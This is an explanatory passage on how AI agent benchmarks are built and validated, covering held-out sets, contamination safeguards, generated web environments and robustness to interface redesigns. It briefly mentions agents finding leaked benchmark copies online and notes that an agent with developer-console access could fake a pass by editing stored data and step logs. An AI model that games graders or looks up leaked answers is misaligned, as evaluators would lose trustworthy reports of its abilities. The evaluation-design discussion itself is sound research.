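In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained models in environments built to resemble a particular benchmark. They first ran a model in that benchmark's environment and had a language model compare failed and successful runs to identify missing skills. They kept a skill if it was missing in at least 10 percent of failed runs, and at least 20 percentage points more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

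For each of these skills, a language model wrote a training environment. Each environment kept the benchmark's relevant policy rules and its tool schemas, which specify each tool's name and input format. A random seed determined the customers, database records and task details, so each seed gave a different task. One environment might require the agent to find a specific flight route in a large database. Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a small add-on to the agent's model for each skill, and combined the add-ons.

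Training raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.9 to 48.2 percent on τ²-Bench and from 26 to 41 percent on SWE-bench Verified. These scores were 8.6 and 10 points higher, respectively, than when the missing skills were described in the prompt instead. Since the training records were new, memorising them wouldn't have helped much. The model may have become better at searching databases in general, or only with these tools and rules.

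Training an agent in an environment that resembles the test is legitimate if the features the two share will also be present in the use that the score is meant to predict. For example, a shop that plans to deploy an agent can reasonably train it on the shop's own tools with invented orders, then test it on new orders. The same training is a problem if the developer presents the score as evidence that the agent can use online shops in general, because other shops have different tools and rules.

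The developer also has to avoid using the scored tasks to diagnose the agent's weaknesses. If the developer uses a failed run on a test task to decide which skills to train, the test has influenced the training even if the training data contains no test records. A developer could avoid this by splitting the tasks first, using one part to find weaknesses and the other only for the final score.

Comparisons with other models need similar care. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with TRACE scored 73.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while the leaderboard lists GPT-5.2-Codex at 72.8. The gap is two of the 500 tasks, which is well within chance. Matching a much larger model is still impressive, but the smaller model's training was aimed at this benchmark. Someone would have to test both models on unfamiliar code with different tools to find out whether the smaller one learned to program better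 in general.

### What to hold out

A held-out set contains tasks, sites or interfaces that developers don't see until the final test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the broader the claim about an agent, the more the held-out set should differ from the material used in development. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable held-out set.

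| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | In the mock shop | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does one task under the same conditions | New examples of the task | Address changes on new orders | 1 of 2 |
| It does one task even when conditions change | Examples under different conditions | Address changes after a redesign | 4 of 10 |
| It does any task in a domain | New tasks, for example on new sites | Returns and refunds in shops it hasn't seen | 3 of 18 |
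| It works across domains | New domains | Spreadsheet or coding tasks | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even though Kapoor and colleagues counted stated plans to create one. Another 17 had no held-out set and no indication of plans to add one. Kapoor and colleagues had to do some guesswork when assigning each benchmark a level of generality, because many developers hadn't made clear how general a claim they intended.

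Suppose an agent scores 82 percent on the mock shop tasks used in development, 79 percent on new orders in the same shop, and 58 percent in a second shop. The 79 percent is an estimate of its performance in the first shop. Estimating its performance in online shops in general would require testing it in several unfamiliar shops, but 58 percent is a better first estimate than 79.

The fall from 79 to 58 could mean that the agent is overfitted, that the second shop is harder, or both. A second agent that nobody tuned on either shop can help check this. If it scores 60 percent on the new orders in the first shop and 57 percent in the second, the second shop is only about 3 points harder. The other 18 points of the first agent's drop are probably due to tuning on the first shop.

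A held-out set loses its value if developers use it repeatedly. If they test twenty scaffolds on 100 hidden tasks and publish the best result, they get the same nine-point excess as before. They should choose a scaffold on the development tasks and then run it once on the held-out set.

### Keeping answers away from agents and developers

Private test sets offer the broadest protection. If the tasks stay secret, models can't learn them in training, agents can't look them up, and developers can't tune scaffolds to them. OpenAI recommends tasks written privately by experts, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Its GDPval benchmark takes this approach and has trained reviewers grade the work. Secrecy is also hard to maintain if the model runs on its developer's servers, because every test sends the tasks there.

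The other drawback of a private test set is that outsiders can't inspect it. Wang and colleagues point out that public benchmarks make results transparent and reproducible, and let researchers build on one another's work. Because SWE-bench Pro has public tasks, OpenAI and a LessWrong author could each inspect them and report that many were broken. In a private set, a wrong answer key could go uncorrected for years. When a developer tests its own models on a private test it wrote, the public also has to trust both the questions and the grading. Publishing a sample of the tasks and letting an independent group inspect the rest would reduce these problems, though each additional reader could leak them.

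Benchmark designers can share tasks more openly if the tasks are dated. If a task depends on something that happened after a model's training data ends, the model can't have learned the answer in training. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, recounts an early example in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to Codeforces, a programming contest site, before 5 September 2021, but none added later. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply the same idea to software repair by continuing to collect recent GitHub issues.

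*LiveBrowseComp* applies it to web search, with 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The team avoided widely reported events and discarded any question that any of three testers could solve within 30 minutes. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort on both. Rankings also changed. In results that Pang and colleagues collected from earlier reports, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro 65.8 to 59.2 percent on BrowseComp but trails it 28.0 to 51.0 percent on *LiveBrowseComp*. The settings behind these figures may differ, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

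Dated sets need constant updating, because each batch becomes outdated as new models train on more recent data. The *LiveBrowseComp* questions are also available on Hugging Face, where the Perplexity agents found copies of other benchmarks. A newer batch may be harder or easier than the last, so a change in score between batches doesn't necessarily mean that agents have changed. Evaluators can compare the difficulty of two batches by running some of the same agents on both, but this adds to the cost.

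A much easier safeguard is a canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that model developers can find and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings and password protection for published tasks. Both depend on other people's cooperation. Han and colleagues note that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload an open copy, and a copy may lack the string. A canary string also can't protect tasks taken from public sources. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified are part of Django and other open-source projects, so they would remain in the training data even if developers removed every benchmark file.

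Blocking lookups is meant to keep agents from finding leaked answers during a run. Pang and colleagues block known dataset pages and code repositories, as well as web addresses and search queries that contain a benchmark's name. Such a filter is easy to add to an existing benchmark, but it doesn't address answers learned in training, and it misses copies on unlisted sites. It can also block legitimate information, so an agent's score may fall for reasons unrelated to leaks.

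Search engines' date filters don't reliably keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, by El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, tested them on forecasting questions about past events. For 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one result contained major information from after the cutoff. For 41 and 55 percent, respectively, results directly revealed the answer. A model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.10 when it used documents with leaks and 0.24 when it used documents without them. The Brier score measures the squared error of forecasts, and always giving 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25, so most of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks. A stored copy of the web from before the cutoff, like the one in OWE-Bench, avoids this problem, but someone has to build it and agents can't use it to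 find anything newer.

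## How are varied environments generated and checked?

Private and dated tasks keep answers away from agents, but people have to write or collect each one. A program can instead produce thousands of versions of the same mock shop, with different customers, pages or rules. These variations defeat an agent that has memorised answers, though not always one that has memorised a procedure. Generators also make mistakes. When people checked 100 tasks from one generator, 5 failed the check. Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so 1,386 tasks built from 231 goals may provide only about as much information as 400 unrelated tasks.

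### From a seed to a finished task

In procedural generation, a program builds each task from a random seed, a number that fixes every random choice the program makes. The same seed always gives the same task, so two evaluators can run identical tests.

For the mock shop, the developer first chooses what may vary, such as the data, the wording of the request, the page layout or the workflow (the steps the shop requires). The program then draws a value for each. Seed 7 might give a customer with six orders, the instruction "Please send order 2291 to 7 Canal Street", an address button inside a menu, and a confirmation page before the change takes effect.

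Next, the program creates the correct end state by copying the starting database and changing the address on order 2291 in the copy, so nobody has to write an answer key by hand. After the run, the grader compares the shop's database with this copy and can catch both a missing change and an unwanted change to another order.

Tasks must also be checked for whether they can be solved, because random choices can conflict. If the program marks order 2291 as shipped, the shop will refuse the change. A scripted solver can attempt every task using the same pages as the agent, and the developer can repair or discard the tasks it doesn't finish. Running an agent that does nothing is a useful second check.

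Finally, the developer reserves some seeds for testing. This protects the test only if the program can produce enough different tasks. If it combines 30 orders with 20 addresses and varies nothing else, it can produce only 600 tasks. After 1,000 random development seeds, about 81 percent of those tasks will have come up at least once, so most test seeds will repeat a task already used in development. To test whether an agent can handle an unfamiliar workflow, the developer also has to keep that workflow out of every development task, because reserving seeds doesn't hold out any particular kind of change.

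### From game levels to whole websites

Procgen (2020) is a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton and Schulman trained agents on a limited number of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and in some games closing the gap required as many as 10,000 training levels.

AndroidWorld (2024) applied the idea to phone apps. It has 116 task templates, and a random seed determines details such as names and dates. WorkArena++ (2024) also randomises details, but its tasks are longer and use business software. In both benchmarks, people wrote the templates and the apps stayed the same.

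Language models can write entire websites, so developers have begun to generate the environments too. In *AutoWebWorld*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 29 sites for less than $4 each in model fees. In *InfiniteWeb*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a cost of $1.93 per site and a median time of about 20 minutes. They contrast this with OSWorld, whose 369 tasks took about 1,800 hours of human work.

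### How deep the variation goes

Changes differ in what they prevent an agent from reusing. The table runs from shallow to deep.

| What changes | In the mock shop | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Names and values | Another order number and address | A memorised answer |
| Wording | "Could the parcel go to my office instead?" | Matching fixed phrases |
| Layout | The address button moves into a menu | Memorised click positions |
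| Workflow | The shop asks for a code before saving | A memorised sequence of steps |
| Rules | Address changes close an hour after purchase | A memorised policy |

An agent might learn to open the order list, find the order number given in the instruction, click "edit address", type the new address and save. If only names and values change between seeds, this procedure passes on every seed, however many there are. The score then shows that the agent can reliably fill in one form in one shop. That may be all the shop's owner needs, but it is weak evidence that the agent would work in other shops.

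The ranking is only approximate, because new data can change the procedure too, for example if the order the agent needs is on the second page of the list. The ranking also doesn't measure difficulty, since an agent that works from screenshots may find a moved button harder to handle than an extra step.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more sharply between new tasks and new environments. It defines an environment by its possible states, the available actions, the effects of those actions, and what the agent sees and receives as feedback. New goals or starting data don't change these rules, so they create new tasks in the same environment. The paper also proposes a test for whether two environments differ. They count as the same, even if their code is very different, when no agent from a chosen group could tell them apart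 by acting in them. The test is easy to pass, because a new background colour is enough to make two environments count as different if the agents see screenshots.

The distinction between new tasks and new environments is hard to apply. Zhang, Kong and colleagues classify InfiniteWeb as a source of new tasks, because its checks cover only the functions that those tasks need. They classify AutoWebWorld, which several of them helped to build, as a source of new environments. InfiniteWeb seems to belong in that category too, because its sites differ in their pages, functions and appearance. Its narrow checks are a reason to doubt some verdicts on whether an agent completed a task, but they don't affect how much the sites vary.

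### What each generator can guarantee

Developers can prove more about a simpler environment. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple one, a grid of 35 slots such as a weekly course timetable. Some slots are empty, and each empty slot has 25 candidates, one of them correct. Some of the wrong candidates break a rule for that slot, such as a price limit. The others are decoys, which satisfy the slot's rule but break a rule for the whole grid, such as a limit on total price. The number of empty slots, from 1 to 21, sets the length of the task, and the number of decoys, from 0 to 25, sets its difficulty.

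Each puzzle has exactly one solution by construction. The generator adds decoys one at a time and accepts a decoy only if it breaks a whole-grid rule under every combination of earlier decoy choices, with correct items in the remaining slots. Any wrong grid that satisfies the single-slot rules must therefore break a whole-grid rule, because the generator checked that combination when it accepted the last of the grid's decoys.

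This guarantees a correct answer key, but agents may still reach the answer without planning. To find decoys quickly, the generator targets upper limits such as total price or total credits, so the correct item may tend to be cheaper or smaller than the decoys. An agent could then learn to pick the smallest item that satisfies the slot's rule. A baseline that always picks this item would show how many puzzles the shortcut solves.

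Websites are harder to check because they have many more possible states. AutoWebWorld limits the problem by starting from a finite state machine, a list of states and the actions that lead from one to another. In the mock shop, a state might record that the order page is open, order 1047 is selected and the address field is empty. The "save" action would require a filled-in address field and lead to a confirmation page.

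GPT-5.1, a language model, proposes, checks and corrects the state machine in separate roles. The checks include whether every final page is reachable and whether each action has a single, fixed effect. A coding agent then turns the state machine into a website. A search program explores the states in order of distance from the start, so the first route it finds to each goal is the shortest. Another program replays these routes in a browser and discards any that fail, leaving 11,663 working routes.

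A successful replay shows that at least one route works on the finished site. It doesn't test other reasonable routes, where an agent may run into a fault in the site. A language model writes the instruction only after this filtering, so the replay can't show whether the instruction is clear. If the route changes order 1047 but the instruction refers to "my recent order", a capable agent may choose a different order. The definition of success can also be too loose. The simplest goal is to reach a certain page, so an agent that saves the wrong address would pass by reaching the confirmation page. Wu and colleagues allow stricter goals that also check the stored values.

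InfiniteWeb relies on software tests instead of a complete map of states. It starts with a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a screenshot of a real page for style. A language model generates 8 to 10 tasks, specifies the data and functions they need, and writes the code and tests. The model then repairs the code until the tests pass, for up to eight attempts. After these repairs, 1.5 percent of sites still had a failing test.

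The tests cover only the functions the tasks need. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider this sufficient because agents mostly stay within that part of the site. This is a reasonable way to save effort in training, but in a benchmark, an agent that tries an unexpected but sensible route could fail because it used a search filter that doesn't work. The same model also writes the code and the tests, so a misunderstanding can appear in both and go unnoticed.

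Human reviewers checked 100 InfiniteWeb tasks for clear instructions, a working site and a correct automatic verdict, and 95 passed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of sound tasks is about 89 to 98 percent. That compares well with the hand-made benchmarks in earlier audits, though the reviewers used different criteria. Even in sound tasks, an agent that can open the browser's developer console could probably fake a pass. The site stores its data and a record of the agent's steps in the browser, and the grader checks both, so the agent would have to change both.

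Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, generate successive versions of one environment instead of separate environments. Their system, ProEvolve, represents a shop as a graph. Its nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer ID or an order ID, and its links are the tools or relations that lead from one to another. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and a coding agent updates the data, tools and tests to match.

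ProEvolve changes an environment in three steps. It first adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, then adds a shortcut, such as a tool that looks up a customer's purchases directly, and finally removes some tools or data. Each sequence gives four versions, including the starting point. Fifty sequences from one shop gave 200 e-commerce environments and 3,000 tasks, and five from an airline system gave 20 environments and 300 tasks. Sequences from the same system share a starting point, so there are only 151 different shops and 16 different airline systems.

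To create a task, ProEvolve picks a connected part of the graph, fills in the necessary data and works through a reference solution. An agent gets credit for each piece of information it finds, whichever tools it uses. This scoring suits changing environments because a correct route in one version may not exist in the next.

The tests ran every changed line of code, though a test can run a line without checking that its result is right. Of the modified shops, 96 percent had no serious tool faults, compared with 13 of the 15 modified airline systems. In one faulty shop, a missing import in the tool code broke 36 tests. ProEvolve removes faulty versions before building on them. Li and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the quality of 200 sampled tasks, and it gave none of them a failing mark on any criterion. Either the tasks are very good or the judge is lenient, and human review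 of a sample would help to show which.

Score differences between versions may also reflect more than one change. GPT-5 completed 56 percent of the steps in tasks on the original shop, 77 percent after ProEvolve added shortcuts and 45 percent after it removed tools. Li and colleagues interpret such differences as effects of single, controlled changes, but each version has its own tasks, so the tasks changed along with the tools. The version with tools removed also contains the two earlier changes. Running the same goals on neighbouring versions would separate these effects.

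Low scores don't show that generated tasks are good, either, because broken tasks also lower scores. The agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 7.4 percent on InfiniteWeb and 24.5 percent on OSWorld, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that InfiniteWeb's tasks are harder. Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for AutoWebWorld from 25 tasks on two sites, where the same agent passed five and Claude Sonnet 4 passed four. The human check makes broken tasks an unlikely explanation for most of InfiniteWeb's gap, but AutoWebWorld's result could have several causes.

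### How much information related variants add

If an agent can change an address in one version of the shop, it can probably do so in a similar version. The second result then adds less information than a result on an unrelated task. Suppose an evaluator makes m variants of each goal, N tasks in total, and results on variants of the same goal have a correlation of r. The variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent tasks. The effective sample size is therefore

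N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

TimeWarp, a benchmark that presents the same goals on different versions of websites, has 231 goals in six versions each, or 1,386 tasks. If the correlation r between an agent's results on two versions of the same goal is 0.5, the tasks carry as much information as 396 independent ones (1,386 divided by 3.5). For an agent that passes half of the tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is then about 4.9 percentage points, instead of the 2.6 it would be if all 1,386 were independent.

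The value of 0.5 for r is only an illustration. For an agent with a 50 percent success rate, it means two variants of a goal get the same verdict 75 percent of the time. Evaluators can estimate r from their own results, and it may differ between agents. An agent that has memorised a procedure will tend to pass every variant of a goal the procedure fits and fail every variant of a goal it doesn't fit, which pushes r towards 1.

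Adding variants soon stops helping. However many there are, the effective sample can't exceed the number of goals divided by r.

| Correlation r | 231 goals, 6 variants each | 231 goals, 100 variants each | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 693 | 1,111 | 1,155 |
| 0.5 | 396 | 457 | 462 |
| 0.8 | 277 | 288 | 289 |

If r is 0.5, going from 6 variants to 100 makes the evaluation almost 17 times as expensive but provides only 1.15 times as much information. The money would be much better spent on writing more goals.

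Correlation between variants helps when measuring the effect of a change. If an agent attempts the same 231 goals before and after a redesign, differences in the difficulty of the goals largely cancel out. With a success rate near 50 percent and a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same goal, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.7 points for two unrelated sets of 231 goals. Variants can therefore be efficient for measuring robustness even when they are inefficient for estimating overall ability.

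The formula also applies to whole environments. All 3,000 of ProEvolve's e-commerce tasks derive from one original shop. Suppose results from the same original shop have a correlation of just 0.1. For estimating an agent's performance across online shops in general, the effective sample size is then about 10, as if the agent had attempted one task in each of ten unrelated shops. Adding more versions of the same shop would not raise this number.

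### General ability or the generator's range?

A score on randomly drawn test seeds estimates how well an agent does on the environments the generator can produce. Applying that score to websites in general requires evidence that the generated sites vary, and stay fixed, in much the same ways as real ones. In AutoWebWorld, for example, every action has a fixed result, so its sites don't test whether an agent can recover when a page only partly loads or another customer buys the last item.

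The best evidence of a wider connection comes from training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks from InfiniteWeb and tested it on benchmarks made by other groups. For comparison, they also trained it on 600 tasks from sites built by Claude Code, a general coding agent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on Claude Code's sites | Trained on InfiniteWeb's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
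| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 23.0% | 23.7% | 28.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop computers) | 24.5% | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| MobileWorld (phones) | 6.4% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Training on the InfiniteWeb sites must have taught the model something useful beyond those sites. One OSWorld task was to switch a code editor to Arabic. The original model didn't see the language in the list and gave up after five steps, while the trained model kept trying other ways until it found the option. The comparison also shows that having many tasks isn't enough by itself. The sites Claude Code generated had fewer pages (4.9 on average, against 12.6 for InfiniteWeb) and less complete functions, and training on them barely helped.

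The gains were uneven. Success rose from 22.9 to 36.9 percent on OSWorld's browser tasks but only from 29.7 to 29.8 percent on its presentation software tasks. Training on AutoWebWorld's data also had uneven results. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.6 to 27.4 percent on nine real websites from WebVoyager, but the trained model scored only 7.3 percent on Google Flights.

Generated sites can be useful for training without being valid tests. They are valid tests only if agents that do better on them also do better on real sites, and there is little evidence of this. The comparisons of InfiniteWeb with OSWorld and of AutoWebWorld with WebVoyager each involved two agents. In each comparison, both benchmarks ranked the agents in the same order, which would happen by chance half the time.

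AgentCE-Bench reports results for 13 models. Within one model family, scores rose from 0.6 percent for the smallest model to 74.7 percent for one with 27 billion parameters, but larger models do better on most tests, so this doesn't show which ability the puzzles measure. The 27-billion-parameter model scored between 68.5 and 79.6 percent in each of the six subject areas, which include travel and meal planning. Yang and colleagues take such consistency as a sign that the subject doesn't bias the results. It could equally mean that the six areas are the same puzzle with different names, since they share a grid and differ only in the items and limits.

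Critics of synthetic environments argue that agents will learn quirks of the generator that don't exist on real platforms. Zhang, Kong and colleagues agree that real data is also needed, but say it rarely includes controlled rule changes. They also largely agree that varied tasks in a fixed environment are enough for an agent that will only work there. For such an agent, they suggest generating variants close to the intended environment. For example, the mock shop's owner could vary the shop's layout and data to get a useful estimate of how the agent would handle small updates to that shop, but not of how it would perform in others.

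To support a broader claim, developers can hold out parts of the generator, such as every shop that requires a confirmation code, and then test on sites from a generator built by another team. As with the two mock shops, an agent trained on neither generator can help show whether a drop in score comes from overfitting or from harder sites. Both generators can still miss the same features of real sites, particularly if the same language model wrote both sets, so some test sites should be real.

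## How do agents fare when web interfaces change?

Agents often fail on a changed website at tasks they completed on the original. In one experiment, realistic changes lowered the success rates of six agents by 18 to 28 percentage points, and that of people by 10 points. Training can make an agent more sensitive to design changes. A small model trained on one design of three websites gained 1 point on that design but lost 9 points on a modern one.

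### Changing only the interface

To measure how an interface affects an agent, an evaluator tests the agent on two designs of a site, keeping the goals, data and grader the same. In the mock shop, the agent would change the address on order 1047 first with an address button on the order page, then with that button inside a menu. If it passes 60 percent of such tasks on the first design and 45 percent on the second, the redesign lowered its pass rate by 15 percentage points. The evaluator should also test people on both designs, because a redesign can make a task harder for everyone.

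When a test compares an agent's performance on two designs of an interface, the grader has to work on both. One of OSWorld's graders rejected correct actions after a website removed a label that the grader relied on. In a comparison of designs, that fault would look like a weakness of the agent.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests agents on websites changed at four layers: the content stored on the site, the state of the server, the network traffic and the page in the browser. It keeps the instruction and the success check fixed, and uses only changes that a competent user could recover from. A run passes if the agent makes every required change to the stored data and leaves protected data alone.

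The six agents' success rates fell by 17.9 to 27.6 points when the interfaces changed. In a study of 140 tasks, people's success rate fell by 10.0 points on the first attempt and by 5.7 points when they repeated the same task. So the changes made the tasks somewhat harder, but the agents lost about 8 to 18 points more than people did on a first attempt.

The agents also failed 39.6 to 68.0 percent of the tasks they had each solved on the original site. These figures are harder to interpret, because an agent that passes a task half the time will often fail it on a second try even if nothing has changed. Running the agents twice on the original site would show how many of these failures are due to chance.

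### Why not use the live web?

Live websites provide real redesigns, but other things change at the same time. Suppose an agent finds the cheapest train ticket on 70 percent of attempts in March and 55 percent in September. The site may have moved its date picker, but it may also have dropped a route, making the stored answer wrong, or added a CAPTCHA like the one an agent met on AssistantBench. Ishmam and Marino (2026) add in *TIMEWARP* that important changes to websites happen so slowly that waiting for them is impractical.

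For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb. They kept the data, dates and page elements constant and left out CAPTCHAs. Agents can't spend real money on these copies, and evaluators can add slow responses or errors, which they couldn't do on a company's live site. But the copies don't get redesigned as live sites do. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes retesting agents on WebArena after seven days to look for natural drift. WebArena's sites run from stored copies, so this test could show little besides chance differences between runs.

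The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds old designs of real websites, but an agent that opens a page nobody archived gets an error. Ishmam and Marino therefore rebuilt old designs as working websites.

### Six designs of the same three sites

The TimeWarp benchmark has an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on the BBC's, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Each site has six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate designs from around 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a minimal design that doesn't represent any period. Each site's data, the 231 goals and their answers are the same in every version.

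The versions differ in layout and function as well as in colours and fonts. On version 1 of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact matches, and long articles have no table of contents. On version 5 of the news site, an agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. Version 5 of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The average shop page has between 4 and 35 elements that an agent can click or fill in, depending on the version.

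Ishmam and Marino tested open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters because they wanted to retrain some of them. The models received each page as HTML, an accessibility tree (a text outline like those screen readers use), a plain screenshot, or a screenshot with marks identifying each element. The table shows results for two models that can read images.

| Model | What it receives | Average | Worst version | Best version | Range |
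|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | Accessibility tree | 23.0% | 19.4% | 27.5% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | Marked screenshot | 11.9% | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | Plain screenshot | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.0 point |
| Gemma-3 12B | Accessibility tree | 18.3% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 6.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | Marked screenshot | 11.0% | 7.4% | 14.8% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | Plain screenshot | 8.8% | 8.1% | 10.7% | 2.6 points |

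With marked screenshots, Qwen's success rate was about eight times as high on its best interface version as on its worst. With plain screenshots, Qwen almost always failed, so the range was tiny. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents working from images are more vulnerable to redesigns than agents working from text. The evidence for this is clear for Qwen but much weaker for Gemma, whose range was only 0.9 points wider with marked screenshots than with the accessibility tree.

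Some of these ranges may also be due to chance. Ishmam and Marino reserved 103 goals for testing and averaged three runs, so a success rate of 20 percent has a standard error of up to 2.3 points. The best and worst of six such scores would differ by up to about 6 points on average even if the design had no effect. The ranges of 6 to 8 points with text are therefore weak evidence of fragility, but the range of 18.8 points is far too large to be due to chance.

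Old designs weren't always the hardest. Qwen did worst on versions 1 and 2 when it worked from marked screenshots, but on version 5 when it worked from text. Older pages tend to have simpler code, so a page that looks awkward can still be easy to read as text.

People had the same 97.1 percent success rate on every version, so the designs didn't make the goals impossible. But the scores are identical partly because of how the study tested people. Participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen version. They then retried, on all six versions, only the tasks they had missed and some that Ishmam and Marino considered harder. For the remaining tasks, one success apparently counted for every version.

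Ishmam and Marino also calculated a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other. It was 75 percent for Qwen-3 4B, a smaller model that reads only text. They attribute such flips to the design, since the goal stays the same. But an agent with a 20 percent chance of passing any task, whatever the design, would flip on 74 percent of goals in six attempts. Isolating the effect of design therefore requires a baseline flip rate from six attempts on one version.

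### Training on one design

TimeWarp's training experiments show how an agent can come to depend on one design. For each training goal, language models drafted a plan, and a person refined it while using a single version of the site. GPT-5 then carried out the plan on each version. Ishmam and Marino trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-5's actions, reasoning, plans and notes from the successful runs, then tested it on the reserved goals. The table shows Qwen-3 4B's success rates.

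| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training a model on version 1 of an interface lowers its success rate on later versions, and the drop grows steadily from version 2 to version 5 as the designs become less like version 1. On version 5, the trained model succeeds on 9.7 percent of tasks, about half the untrained model's 18.8 percent. A company that tested only on version 1 would miss this harm, because the success rate there rises from 22.0 to 23.0 percent after training, a difference small enough to be chance.

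Training on version 5 had the opposite effect, raising the model's score by 1.3 points on version 5 and lowering it by 8.4 on version 1. The problem is therefore that the model learned habits that suit one design, not that old websites are bad training material.

Training on versions 1 to 5 raised the success rate on version 6, which the model hadn't seen, from 23.0 to 29.7 percent. This gain of 6.7 points was smaller than the average gain of 11.4 points on the five training versions, so some of the improvement didn't carry over to the new design.

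Variety may not be the only reason for the gain on version 6. Each extra version also added another set of demonstrations, so training on five versions used about five times as many demonstrations as training on one. A fairer test would compare training on one version with training on five while keeping the total number of demonstrations the same.

The result also varied between models. Training on versions 1 to 5 raised Llama-3.1 8B from 0.8 to 26.2 percent on version 6, but lowered a version of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length from 29.5 to 27.9 percent. Training the Qwen model on version 1 halved its success rate on that same version, from 29.1 to 14.6 percent, so overfitting can't be the only reason it did poorly on other designs after this training.

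Ishmam and Marino also give a mathematical argument for training on more designs. Suppose the designs an agent will meet are random draws from some distribution, and training uses k of them with M examples each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new design exceeds the training loss by at most

B√(L / 2kM) + B√(L / 2k), where L = log(4|Θ| / δ).

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and |Θ| is the number of different models that training could produce. The first term shrinks as the total number of examples grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of designs grows. Under this bound, more examples from one design therefore can't substitute for more designs.

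The formula is useful for intuition but not for prediction. For a model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters trained on five designs, the second term is more than 60,000 times B, although no loss can exceed B. The formula also assumes that future designs come from the same distribution as the training designs, which nobody can check in advance.

A developer could instead retrain the agent after each redesign, but the agent can then lose some of what it learned before. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, performance on version 6 fell.

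### Event logs and the sensitivity gap

TimeWarp changes a whole design at once, so it can't show which part of a page caused a failure. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) can change one control at a time, such as a date picker. The benchmark has six Russian-language mock sites, including a grocery service, a railway booking site and a hotel search.

The sites log events, and the grader reads only this log. In the mock shop, saving a new address might record an "address changed" event with the order number and the new address. The event would be the same whether the agent used a button or a menu, so one success condition would work for both. In WebPageBench, a typical hotel task requires events for the right city, dates and number of guests, and a run passes only if the log meets every condition.

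The conditions don't specify an order, so the benchmark can't include a task in which order matters unless the site enforces that order. Emelyanov and colleagues also haven't tested whether an agent could trigger the right events without doing the task properly. But the grader still works when the page's appearance or code changes, so it is well suited to comparing interfaces.

The benchmark has 65 handwritten tasks. The researchers made 87 variants from 25 of them, keeping the same instructions and success conditions. Seventy variants change one control, for example by replacing a pop-up calendar with a field for typing the date. Another 12 change only the colour theme, and five change three controls together.

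For a scaffold h and a control w, let D be the original tasks that have a variant of that control, and V those variants. If S is the agent's success rate, the sensitivity gap is

Δ(h, w) = S(D) − S(V).

An agent that passes 80 percent of the original date tasks and 50 percent of their variants has a gap of 30 points. Someone would still have to compare the logs of the paired runs to find out why the agent failed, because a typed date field changes the number of steps and the layout as well as the skill required.

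The formula can also be misleading when some tasks have more variants than others. Suppose an agent passes task A and all three of its variants, but fails task B and its only variant. It passes 50 percent of the originals and 75 percent of the variants, so the gap is −25 points, even though changing the interface never changed a verdict. In WebPageBench, for example, hotel tasks can have three date variants and railway tasks two. Computing the gap for each original task and then averaging those gaps would avoid the problem.

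Emelyanov and colleagues haven't reported a sensitivity gap for any agent or control. WebPageBench can be used to measure sensitivity to an interface, but the published results don't yet do so because they combine original tasks and variants in a single score. The 152 tasks are also less informative than 152 unrelated ones would be, since more than half are variants of the same 25 tasks.
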